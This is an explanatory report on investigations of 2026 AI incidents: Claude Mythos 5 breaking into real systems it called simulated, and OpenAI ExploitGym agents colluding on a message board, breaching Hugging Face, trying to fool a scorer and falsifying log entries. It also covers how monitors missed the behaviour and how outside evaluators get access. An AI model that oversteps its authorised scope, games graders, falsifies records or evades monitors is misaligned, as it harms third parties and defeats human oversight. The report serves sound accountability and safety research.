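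Resampling also undermined the most hopeful finding in the July report. The research model had stopped its attack when it recognised a real company, which Anthropic had taken as a tentative sign that newer models behave better. But when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases. If each further ten actions gave it another independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. The figure would be much lower if a model that fails to stop at first tends to keep going. Anthropic does not know which assumption is closer to the truth.

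Anthropic also tested for momentum by inserting a message reminding Mythos 5 that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when this message was the last thing it read before acting, but in only 40% when three of its own turns came between the message and the action.

The company also interrupted the run at many points to ask Mythos 5 whether it might be affecting real systems. The model acknowledged this in up to 88% of its answers shortly after choosing its plan, but in only about 15% by action 250. The model acknowledged possible harm about twice as often (27% compared with 13%) when told that operators would not read the answer. The wording of the questions affected the answers, so these figures are weaker evidence than the edits.

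Mythos 5 explicitly called its surroundings simulated at 234 actions. At 44 of these, a tool that translates activations into sentences produced text suggesting the surroundings were real, which hints that the model had doubts it didn't state. The tool's output can be made up, and Anthropic treats the result as inconclusive.

The tests make a purely honest mistake unlikely, but they do not establish that Mythos 5 knew it was attacking real systems. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading. It still calls the behaviour misaligned, because the model interpreted evidence in ways that let it continue and was willing to risk harm to finish its task. The forensics post's definition requires knowledge, so it remains unclear whether the behaviour was misaligned in that sense.

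A separate investigation reached similar conclusions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access in its own test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. According to AISI (2026), in the worst case the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code.

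Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated that test in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They found similar but weaker results in other companies' models. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. This is a useful correction to the forensics post, which lists a model's belief that it is in a harmless simulation as a benign explanation.

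The victims could not have worked this out. The security company might have seen from its logs that somebody had used its leaked credentials, but not that the intruder was a model doing an exercise, or that the model had considered and dismissed the possibility that PyPI was real. Anthropic has since published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check that part. But the transcript alone is compatible with an honest mistake. Outsiders would need to run the same version of the model to repeat the tests that cast doubt on this explanation, and they would need its activations to look for hidden doubts.

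Anthropic's own evidence also has limits. Other models graded most of the results, and the company could not check every grade by hand. Reruns that start late in a transcript also include what the model has already done, so they may overestimate how readily it would misbehave from a fresh start.

### Tracing the cause into training or deployment

Tests of this kind can show what influenced the model during a run, but not how it came to respond that way. How the model was deployed is often easier to trace, through configuration records, contracts and interviews. Anthropic believes that none of the four break-ins would have happened if the exercises had been sealed off as intended. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), nobody noticed sooner because Anthropic generally had automated systems review only a sample of the transcripts afterwards, though it monitored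 some high-risk tests as they ran.

Anthropic searched its training records much as METR had proposed. It found mild forms of biased reasoning, such as arguing that an action was technically within the rules, in 2% of Mythos 5's training episodes late in the run. The rate was 2.5% for Mythos 5.1, which behaves much better, so such reasoning in training cannot by itself explain why Mythos 5 behaved worse.

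A narrower search gave a better lead. In about 0.025% of training episodes, Mythos 5 justified reckless, dishonest or destructive acts by saying that its surroundings were simulated. Most of these episodes involved mock websites whose faults blocked the intended solution. The model guessed passwords, invented data and in one case paid with a colleague's credit card. It was right that the websites were fake, but it may have learned to assume it was in a simulation whenever it was unsure. However, the behaviour became less frequent during training, so the rewards do not seem to have consistently encouraged it.

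Anthropic also examined its staff's choice between two versions of Mythos 5. One had been trained on tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, where it could earn a reward only by accepting failure. The company suspected that such tasks made the model lazy, and employees found the version trained without them much more usable. That version scored slightly worse on alignment, but the difference was within the normal variation between runs, and Anthropic released it. It now considers this decision a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour. An outsider with only the weights could not have learned that another version existed.

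To test this explanation, Anthropic resumed training from a midway checkpoint with a wider range of alignment tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, the checkpoint averaged about 5.2, the released Mythos 5 averaged 4.1 and the new version averaged 2.8. This supports the explanation, but the new version was trained on a wider set of tasks than the one Anthropic had left out, so the experiment does not show how much the omitted tasks alone would have helped.

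METR suggests retraining without suspect data, which tests whether a behaviour depends on those data. Anthropic did the reverse and trained a model on 80 real training environments in which cheating had been rewarded or could have been. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, this model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the released models Anthropic tested did. So training that rewards cheating can produce such behaviour, but it may not have done so in Mythos 5, and Anthropic did not identify a single root cause.

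This step needs the deepest access: training episodes and their scores, checkpoints, change logs, and staff who can speak freely. Interviews can reveal problems that don't appear in the data. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms. An investigator who saw only the automated warnings might have assumed that someone had acted on them.

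### Checking the fix

A test can show that a repair worked only if the unrepaired model fails it. None of Anthropic's released models, including Mythos 5, attacked Hugging Face in the simplified simulation, so a newer model's success there doesn't show improvement. A simulated exercise modelled on the break-ins was more useful because Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1.

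Part of that improvement may not carry over to real systems. The newer models did harm only after saying that their surroundings were fake, and in these tests they were right. Anthropic cannot tell how they would have behaved if they had been wrong, as Mythos 5 was. The test also gave the models little chance to look good, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

Other fixes concern the exercises. Anthropic now asks testers to state what is off limits, and to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", which may be false. The experiment with the reminder suggests that such limits can become less effective over a long run, but that reminder came after the model had been breaking out for some time. A rule given at the start may work better, as a more explicit ban on internet access did in UK AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra.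 An investigator should test the rule over runs as long as the original, which lasted between 10 and 34 hours in these incidents.

The investigator should test monitors on transcripts of the incident, with the model's original reasoning left in. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour. An older system that reviews transcripts afterwards flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the monitor, itself a Claude model, accepted the model's claims to be in a simulation. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the system flagged about 50%. But the monitor would probably have missed the research model's attack if that model had not written about the harm it had caused. A developer that monitors only the reasoning or only the actions would therefore have missed one of these attacks.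 The investigator should try both kinds of monitoring on the old transcripts, and then on new ones in which the model gives a different excuse.

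## A worked example: the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack

Anthropic did most of the investigation of its own models itself. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let three outsiders examine raw records while its own inquiry was still under way, and both sides published their reports on 26 August 2026. Comparing the two reports shows what the outsiders added and how the terms they worked under limited them.

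### What happened

OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. Each task requires an agent to break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, and some are probably impossible. Tens of thousands of agents were meant to work separately, without access to the internet.

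The agents shared a server for installing software, and on 8 July some of them began leaving each other messages on it. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. They didn't submit the flags immediately because they had inferred from a paper about ExploitGym that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had got its flag the wrong way. According to METR, OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags right away. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer, and many came to think that Hugging Face might hold useful information about it.

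On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face users' login credentials on the open internet. The next day agents got Hugging Face's servers to reveal internal files and then to run commands. By OpenAI's count, they ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents might be responsible until 20 July.

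### Three visits instead of one

The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. OpenAI set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed to seven questions. These covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration, and whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last question.

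The investigators were due to spend two days on site at the end of July. OpenAI first provided about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more, all chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. The complete set of messages arrived late on the final day. In their first draft, the investigators wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions.

On a second visit in early August, the investigators tested how complete the transcripts were by taking a random sample of messages and looking for the agent that had written each one. Of 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack, they could trace only three. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

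For the third visit, in mid-August, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, covering every ExploitGym run by either of the two models that mentioned the message board's address during the week of the attack. With these, the investigators traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that had sent them, and another six to a likely author. METR concluded that the agents in its transcripts had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. One untraced message in 100 is compatible with up to 4.7% of the messages having come from other agents, so the sample could not support a much stronger claim.

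The fuller records changed the findings. Until the third visit, the investigators had mistaken the name of the most important coordinating agent for the name of a project phase, and hadn't known that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. Other investigators could copy this check. They should ask for records selected by a rule they can verify, then take random entries from one record and try to find them in another.

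Over the six days, the investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They used about $400,000 of free API credits, mostly to have AI agents read the transcripts.

### What Hugging Face could see

With its own server logs, Hugging Face was able to report on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had carried out the intrusion from start to finish and had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no tampering with public models. Elcomsoft, a maker of forensic software, noted that Hugging Face did not yet know whose system it was.

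Hugging Face's later technical timeline describes the attacker as "an autonomous AI agent", in the singular, in the passages skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Fortune reported that OpenAI had contributed to the timeline, so even this account was not purely the victim's. When the timeline came out, Willison (2026) observed that OpenAI had still not explained how its agents had escaped from their test environment.

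Identifying the attacker required records from both OpenAI and Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them during its own response, and its investigators had also found the address of OpenAI's software server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, describes this exchange as the moment OpenAI learned it was responsible.

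Hugging Face's logs were enough to stop the attack and list much of the damage, but they could not show how many agents had taken part, what their task had been or why they had chosen Hugging Face.

### What the messages added

About 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files to the message board, and these show an organised effort. One agent with a large budget sent roughly a tenth of all work assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 transcripts, nine agents had received work traceable to it. Agents posted holds and vetoes to keep others from interfering with shared equipment. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically.

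Some agents asked others to experiment on the scorer at the risk of failing their own tasks. Because of that risk, they looked for agents whose budgets were nearly used up. One agent that had promised to take part tried to delay, and another pressed it to keep its word because the result would help hundreds of others.

By the afternoon of 11 July, about 60% of the messages and files concerned Hugging Face. The count of about 700 agents that joined the attack came from a search of the transcripts, because the board alone could not show it. The messages were also strings of abbreviations that the investigators could seldom interpret without knowing what the writer was doing at the time.

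The number of agents affects the remedy. If a single agent had carried out the attack, shutting it down would have been enough. With hundreds of agents sharing credentials and methods, OpenAI also had to close the channel between them and remove what they had left there. OpenAI learned this when, on 19 July, agents in a separate run found a signing key and forging code that earlier agents had left on the server and used them to regain administrator access.

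### What the reasoning added

Agents searching Hugging Face's private datasets might have been looking for solutions to their tasks or for information about the scorer, and their actions would look much the same either way. The investigators therefore had an AI system read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and record every motive it found. It recorded an interest in the scorer for 97 agents and in solutions or other agents' runs for 89. When it had to name one main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60 agents and solutions or runs for about 30.

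Those last two figures are rough, because METR had no time to check the labels in detail and thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart. The messages still support the general conclusion, since they show that the agents had already confirmed their method of generating flags. METR and Redwood argued to Forlini that the agents could already produce the answers and needed a way to make them look legitimate.

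The reasoning also shows that agents knew the attack was out of bounds. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. In scans of 10 to 30 transcripts, the investigators found many such admissions and no agent that had concluded hacking Hugging Face was part of its task.

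This is much clearer evidence than the reasoning of Claude Mythos 5, which kept describing real systems as simulated. An investigator who saw only the actions of OpenAI's agents could have thought that they had misunderstood their instructions, and recommended clearer ones. The agents' reasoning makes it doubtful that clearer instructions would have been enough.

A few agents held back. One recognised the activity as malicious and refused to join. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset because it considered this social engineering, although it had itself found the stolen credentials and devised the first successful attack on Hugging Face's servers. Across all the transcripts, between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

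### What the investigators could not establish

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The investigators could not query this model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said that its own researchers had no access either. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the investigators could use.

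Without the main model, the investigators could not test whether the motives in the agents' reasoning caused them to join the attack. With access, they could have resampled the moment when an agent joined, as Anthropic did with its own incidents, but this time telling the agent that no scorer would read its transcript. If it joined just as often, fear of the scorer would be a poor explanation. OpenAI had good reason to lock away a model that had just broken into another company, but it encrypted the model rather than deleting it, so it could still run such tests in an isolated environment.

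Agents had deliberately falsified log entries in at least 96 transcripts, over 7% of the set. All the cases the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot, but they could not rule out subtler ones, and their first search for deception had missed the falsification. Investigators can usually check an agent's reasoning against the log. Here they also had to check the log against the reasoning, and they found no sign that agents had manipulated their reasoning to fool the scorer. Logs kept by someone else, such as Hugging Face, would be a further check.

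The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. The investigators estimated them from moments when an agent saw the real time, such as when it asked its computer for the date. They tested this method by hiding about 139,000 known times and predicting them. The median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of predictions were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. The overall chronology is probably sound, but where known times are sparse, the report is weak evidence about which of two agents did something first.

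The amount of text was a more serious problem. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long. If the average was two million, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65 working years to read all 1,300. The investigators had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attackers, do most of the reading.

These agents made mistakes that took some time to notice. One left a lot of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they read about. For example, one attacker submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. One analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive, and a second suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the submission.

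METR noticed no lies in Sol's analysis but could not rule them out. This matters most for the finding that the agents seldom tried to deceive humans, which rests largely on Sol's searches. The investigators could have reduced the risk by having another developer's open-weight model repeat the main searches on OpenAI's machines, and by personally reading a random sample of the results.

The published report contains less evidence than the investigators saw. The private version had more than 100 excerpts of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, citing its intellectual property, and the investigators paraphrased others. Some paraphrases contain guesses, which the report labels. OpenAI also removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. Outsiders therefore cannot repeat the count of motives or check whether the quoted passages are typical.

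### OpenAI's own report

OpenAI described what happened in the months before and the days after the period it had given METR, and much of what it disclosed was unflattering. Agents posted the first request for help on the software server on 12 May, during training. Around 26 May, a team inside the company noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to ExploitGym agents doing the same, but the people on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

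On 5 July, after the server failed under the agents' traffic, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server and restarted the tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response had not understood what the messages between agents meant. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

The report also looks for causes in training. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program that it could test but not see. It broke into the place where the original program was stored, copied the program and received a reward. OpenAI found that probing of forbidden infrastructure became more common over one of the training runs that contributed to the main model. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level in that run, but the more serious kinds increased sharply.

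Task difficulty mattered too. The 198 tasks that no model had solved made up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was discussed about 47 times as often as one that some model had solved. OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason more were more likely to join the board. These findings fit METR's answer to the question about ExploitGym, that an impossible task leads agents to search widely for ways to cheat. But many agents with impossible tasks had also had training that rewarded such searches. An outside investigation that could examine the test but not the training was bound to find more fault with the test.

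OpenAI's report calls the incident an outlier that resulted from a rare combination of events. That description seems generous, because the report's own timeline includes agents improvising message boards in training two months earlier and an attack on OpenAI's internal systems a week later. On 19 July agents gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. Some of them ran on a different internal model, from the same family as GPT-6 Astra. METR did not examine any of this.

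The two reports disagree in places, which is useful to anyone judging either of them.

- *Motive.* OpenAI describes the agents as trying to find or steal solutions. METR found that most were mainly after information about the scorer.
- *Falsified records.* OpenAI states that no attempt it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors see. METR found false entries in the transcripts that OpenAI had given it. Both statements could be true if the monitors use a different record, but neither report explains this.
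- *Credentials.* OpenAI counts 14 working Hugging Face credentials in the batch that an agent found on 10 July. METR counts two, possibly because of an error by its analysis agents.

The disagreement about falsified records matters most in practice, because OpenAI's main remedy is to monitor agents' reasoning and actions much more widely. The company writes that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. It also reports that the system prompt and software it uses in production can cut the tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold. OpenAI produced both results itself, and its researchers already knew what this incident looked like. It brought in the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but does not say which ones.

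Agreement between the reports is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI had seen several drafts of METR's report and used the investigation in its own analysis. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication. Neither report explains why a large share of the agents, including every leading coordinator of the attack that METR had identified, stopped at the same moment around 01:30 on 12 July. Forlini noted that OpenAI had also left out the exact prompt and the agents' real messages to each other. METR published many of the messages but only summarised the prompt.

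### Was it independent?

Critics thought the team was too small and its questions too narrow. They also objected that the team had relied on a model from the attack to read the evidence. Some refused to call the report independent, since OpenAI could redact it, comment on drafts and decide whether to invite the investigators back. They argued that OpenAI got credit for outside scrutiny without submitting to much of it. They wanted something closer to an air-crash investigation, by a body with full access and control over what it publishes.

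One critic went further and argued that the investigators should have withdrawn. The only transcript they received from before 6 July shows agents already coordinating on an earlier message board in June. The critic's view was that the investigators couldn't explain the attack without being able to trace that coordination back to its start.

METR's work depends on good relations with AI companies, and it did not want to discourage them from calling in outsiders after future incidents. It admits that these concerns affected its decisions about drafting, editing and redactions, but stands by its substantive conclusions. METR and Redwood called the exercise an excellent precedent.

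The record gives METR some support. The report contains findings that OpenAI is unlikely to have welcomed, and one that is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own statement about its logs. The investigators also seem to have gained leverage from being free to describe the limits of their work. On 3 August they asked for broader data, but OpenAI preferred to proceed with the data they already had. Four days later they submitted a draft that warned they might have missed important events, and OpenAI then offered the broader data.

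METR also states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. This is a useful assurance about missing facts. But METR also made edits in response to OpenAI's comments on emphasis and tone, and readers cannot tell from the assurance how much those comments changed the impression the report gives.

The critics' objection about scope is stronger. Readers can see where a report has been redacted, but they can't see which questions nobody was allowed to ask unless the investigators list them, as METR did. The seven questions did not cover the missed warnings in May and June, the rewards in training or the later attack on OpenAI's systems, and the public knows only what OpenAI chose to say about them.

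Withdrawing would probably have made matters worse. No law required OpenAI to commission an outside report, so the public would have had only the company's account, including its version of the motive and its assurance about the logs. METR accurately titled its report an investigation of the agents' "behavior, reasoning and collaboration". Anyone who cites it as an independent investigation of the whole incident, or of OpenAI, is claiming more than METR did.

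### METR's July questions

A month before the report, METR listed what an investigation of this kind should establish, according to The Decoder. By that standard, the investigation did well at establishing what the agents did but badly at explaining why they were disposed to do it.

| METR's question in July | Status after the August report |
|---|---|
| Which models took part, and under what conditions? | Mostly answered; OpenAI removed some context about the main model |
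| What safeguards were in place? | Partly answered: the filters against hacking were off, but METR could not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked |
| How did the agents' reasoning develop? | Answered from the text, but not tested by rerunning the main model |
| Did agents collude? | Answered: yes, on a large scale |
| Did they deceive anyone? | Partly answered: they tried to deceive the scorer and got around security checks; the search for deception of humans depended on GPT-5.6 Sol |
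| Was this part of a wider pattern? | Out of scope; OpenAI's own report describes earlier and later cases |
| Would the agents have done worse in other circumstances? | Out of scope, and nobody could test it without the main model |
| Did training reinforce the behaviour, and did it appear suddenly? | Out of scope; OpenAI published its own analysis of parts of the training |
| Will the remedy address the cause? | Out of scope; OpenAI published preliminary tests of its own |

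## Agreeing the terms on which outsiders get in

METR could not say whether training had encouraged the attack on Hugging Face, because its agreement with OpenAI did not cover training. The terms of access determine much of what an outsider can find, and they vary a good deal, even between the same two parties. Three of METR's publications on Anthropic from September to November 2026 each had different terms. Anthropic could edit the text of one and veto publication of another. It could remove non-public information from the third, but METR alone decided the conclusions.

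### What an agreement has to settle

A narrow scope exposes fewer of a company's secrets and takes less of its staff's time, but evaluators want room to follow up on what they find. It also matters a great deal whether the agreement covers a model or a company. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR asked each of four companies for its most capable internal model and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, regardless of what the companies were releasing. An agreement to test a product before launch would have missed any model that a company kept for itself.

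Companies also want evaluators to finish quickly, usually before a release, but evaluators rarely know at the start which records they will need. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access through an interface, plus scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. For its later study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at the company for just over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

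A fixed inspection period favours a company that is slow to deliver records, as OpenAI was during the first visit after the Hugging Face attack. Evaluators can protect themselves by having the period start only when the agreed records arrive.

The agreement also has to say which systems and staff the evaluators can reach. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR as saying that, in the eleven-week study, Anthropic supplied figures on its training runs and computing power, benchmark scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future model. METR also held about fifteen interviews. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests, but that the access still exceeded METR's expectations. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, so its estimate depends on Anthropic's own scores for them.

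An agreement should let evaluators speak to staff in private. Staff know what the numbers mean and which are missing, though interviews take up their time and they may disclose something they shouldn't. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR asked Anthropic whether any employee had blown the whistle over the company's report, but a company is a poor source for that answer.

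A company that pays for its own inspection can bring in large firms with staff to spare, but the evaluator then has a client who may hire someone else next year. When Anthropic agreed to pay the consultancy Accenture to put evaluators inside the company, it said that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). METR relies on donations and undertakes to disclose any conflict of interest that it can't remove, though it accepts free use of companies' models. This is less worrying than a fee as long as evaluators use the models for the inspection itself, as METR mostly did at Anthropic, but they should publish the value of that access.

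Security duties protect the company from losing its secrets through the evaluator, and the evaluator from suspicion when something leaks. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and gives every unreleased model a codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even among colleagues who know the model's identity. Only the researchers working on a model can see its outputs.

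Such duties can keep the people who know most about a company out of public debate about it. METR, for example, tells its staff as a matter of policy not to make sweeping remarks about a company based on non-public information, except in official communications.

If a developer learns the questions in an evaluator's private test, it can train its next model on them, deliberately or not. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) argues that an evaluation has to protect the evaluator's privacy as well as the developer's. The security clause should therefore bind both sides.

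### Redaction, approval and disagreement

Some companies want the right to approve an evaluator's report as well as redact it, so that they can block the report or bargain over its wording. They say both rights protect trade secrets and guard against misuse. The right to redact is much easier to defend, because an evaluator can tell readers that something is missing, whereas nobody learns of a report that a company has vetoed.

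Some redactions do little harm. Sato, a METR staff member, wrote that the published version of METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 left out details of a checklist that OpenAI had answered, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He said that none of it affected the conclusions.

Anthropic went further in the 2025 review of its sabotage report. It gave METR the report with and without redactions and asked it to comment publicly on four points: what kind of material was missing, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the company had fairly weighed the public interest, and whether any of the missing material bore on METR's disagreements. METR found the redactions justified and identified only two that mattered to its assessment, both about how Anthropic's models differed from one another. The final report included a statement that METR had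 seen this information. Any agreement that lets a company redact a review could include the same four questions with little extra work for the company.

Companies usually see a draft so they can correct errors and spot secrets. An earlier draft of METR's 2025 review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version listed 9 and 3. METR published both counts, so readers can question the drop. It may be harmless, because Anthropic improved its own report in response to the draft and answered some questions directly. It could also mean that METR softened its criticism.

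Evaluators and companies will sometimes disagree about a risk report's conclusion. In May 2026, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automating its research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. In November, METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

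METR could publish both disagreements, but Anthropic did not have to act on either. A company can reasonably insist that its managers make the final decision, since they answer for it. The evaluator wants to ensure that someone senior has to consider its objection. An agreement can require this without giving the evaluator a veto, for instance by guaranteeing a written reply within a month and a hearing before the board.

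### The arrangements tried so far

The *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, came from the first of these arrangements to cover several companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought, and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wanted to know whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not make the deployment very hard to shut down. According to URIBurner's summary, also titled *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), the evidence included 44 documented incidents of misalignment, and 16% of successes on hard tasks involved cheating.

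METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which non-public facts METR could use, but they had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy. METR described this as a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, some of which had required it to submit reports for approval.

Each company could also leave the project without anyone announcing it, until it approved the release of any of its information. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew, or whether the four stayed because their results were tolerable. The option also gave each company leverage in negotiating what METR could publish. METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies influenced the project's design, including this option. It set a fairly high bar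 for contesting redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and dropped some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman said they would welcome embedded evaluators. Anthropic soon named Faculty, Accenture's AI arm, as its first embedded evaluator, and OpenAI planned to let outside groups test models during training, according to Stan (2026) in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*.

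The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR, replied on 18 September with a letter of conditions. Its dozens of signatories included the prominent computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), the signatories demanded the same access to systems, data, tools and premises as the company's own assessors have. They also asked for access to the board, freedom to publish, protection from retaliation, and several evaluators with different specialities and outlooks at each company. The groups behind the letter have an interest in this work because they would do it themselves, but the conditions would apply equally to a competitor such as Accenture.

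On 14 October METR published a statement of its approach. Under the terms it described, METR may tell readers whether a company has used its right to redact and whether any finding depends significantly on what was removed. The next day, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic also named SecureBio as an evaluator and said it was in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face. It wrote that it aimed to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

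| Arrangement (2026) | What the evaluators could reach | What the company could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| *Frontier Risk Report*, May | Internal models with raw reasoning; non-public information on their use and monitoring | Remove non-public facts, or leave the project unannounced before approving any |
| METR on Mythos 5.1, September | The model with its reasoning visible; benchmark scores; one interview | Review and edit it |
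| Evaluator Forum's letter, September (a demand) | Everything the company's own assessors can reach, and the board | Nothing that would limit the freedom to publish |
| METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, October | One internal report | Veto it or remove any part |
| METR's study of Anthropic's progress, November | Internal data for eleven weeks; about fifteen interviews | Remove non-public facts, with METR free to say so |

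In their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had the right to block their text. Anthropic removed nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions. They had agreed to these terms before Anthropic's October announcement and expected different ones in future. Still, evaluators who know that a company can block their work may write more cautiously from the start, and a record of redactions would not show that.

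Apollo Research argues for deep access on different grounds. Developers have sensitive evidence about their training runs that could make their safety claims more credible, but they can't publish it. An outsider could examine it and report only the conclusion. Apollo also thinks that detecting scheming takes skills that developers have little commercial reason to build, and that outside specialists could spread the cost of those skills over several companies. Apollo says this works only if such assessments become normal practice rather than a one-off deal with a willing developer.

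In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), METR's Ajeya Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, doubts that it is enough for evaluators to publish their conclusions while the evidence stays private. Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make standardised claims an auditor could confirm or reject. An accountant can publish a one-line opinion because other accountants know roughly what work lies behind it. Without shared methods, two competent evaluators could read the same private evidence and reach different conclusions, and the public would have no way to tell which was right.

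### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's 5 November assessment was a test case for this dispute. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

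Readers can follow one part of the argument. Anthropic has its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that, since October 2025, scores on this index had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions, such as how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

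At the lower end, Anthropic would have made about 13 months of progress at the old pace in the past year, and at the upper end, nearly three years' worth. The estimate fell to 1.4 when other developers' models were included. METR thought this might be because Anthropic's older models had scored too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

Other evidence would have helped to choose between these figures, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.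 According to Mowshowitz, the missing material included an analysis of possible bottlenecks, which a reader would need to judge whether the acceleration is likely to continue.

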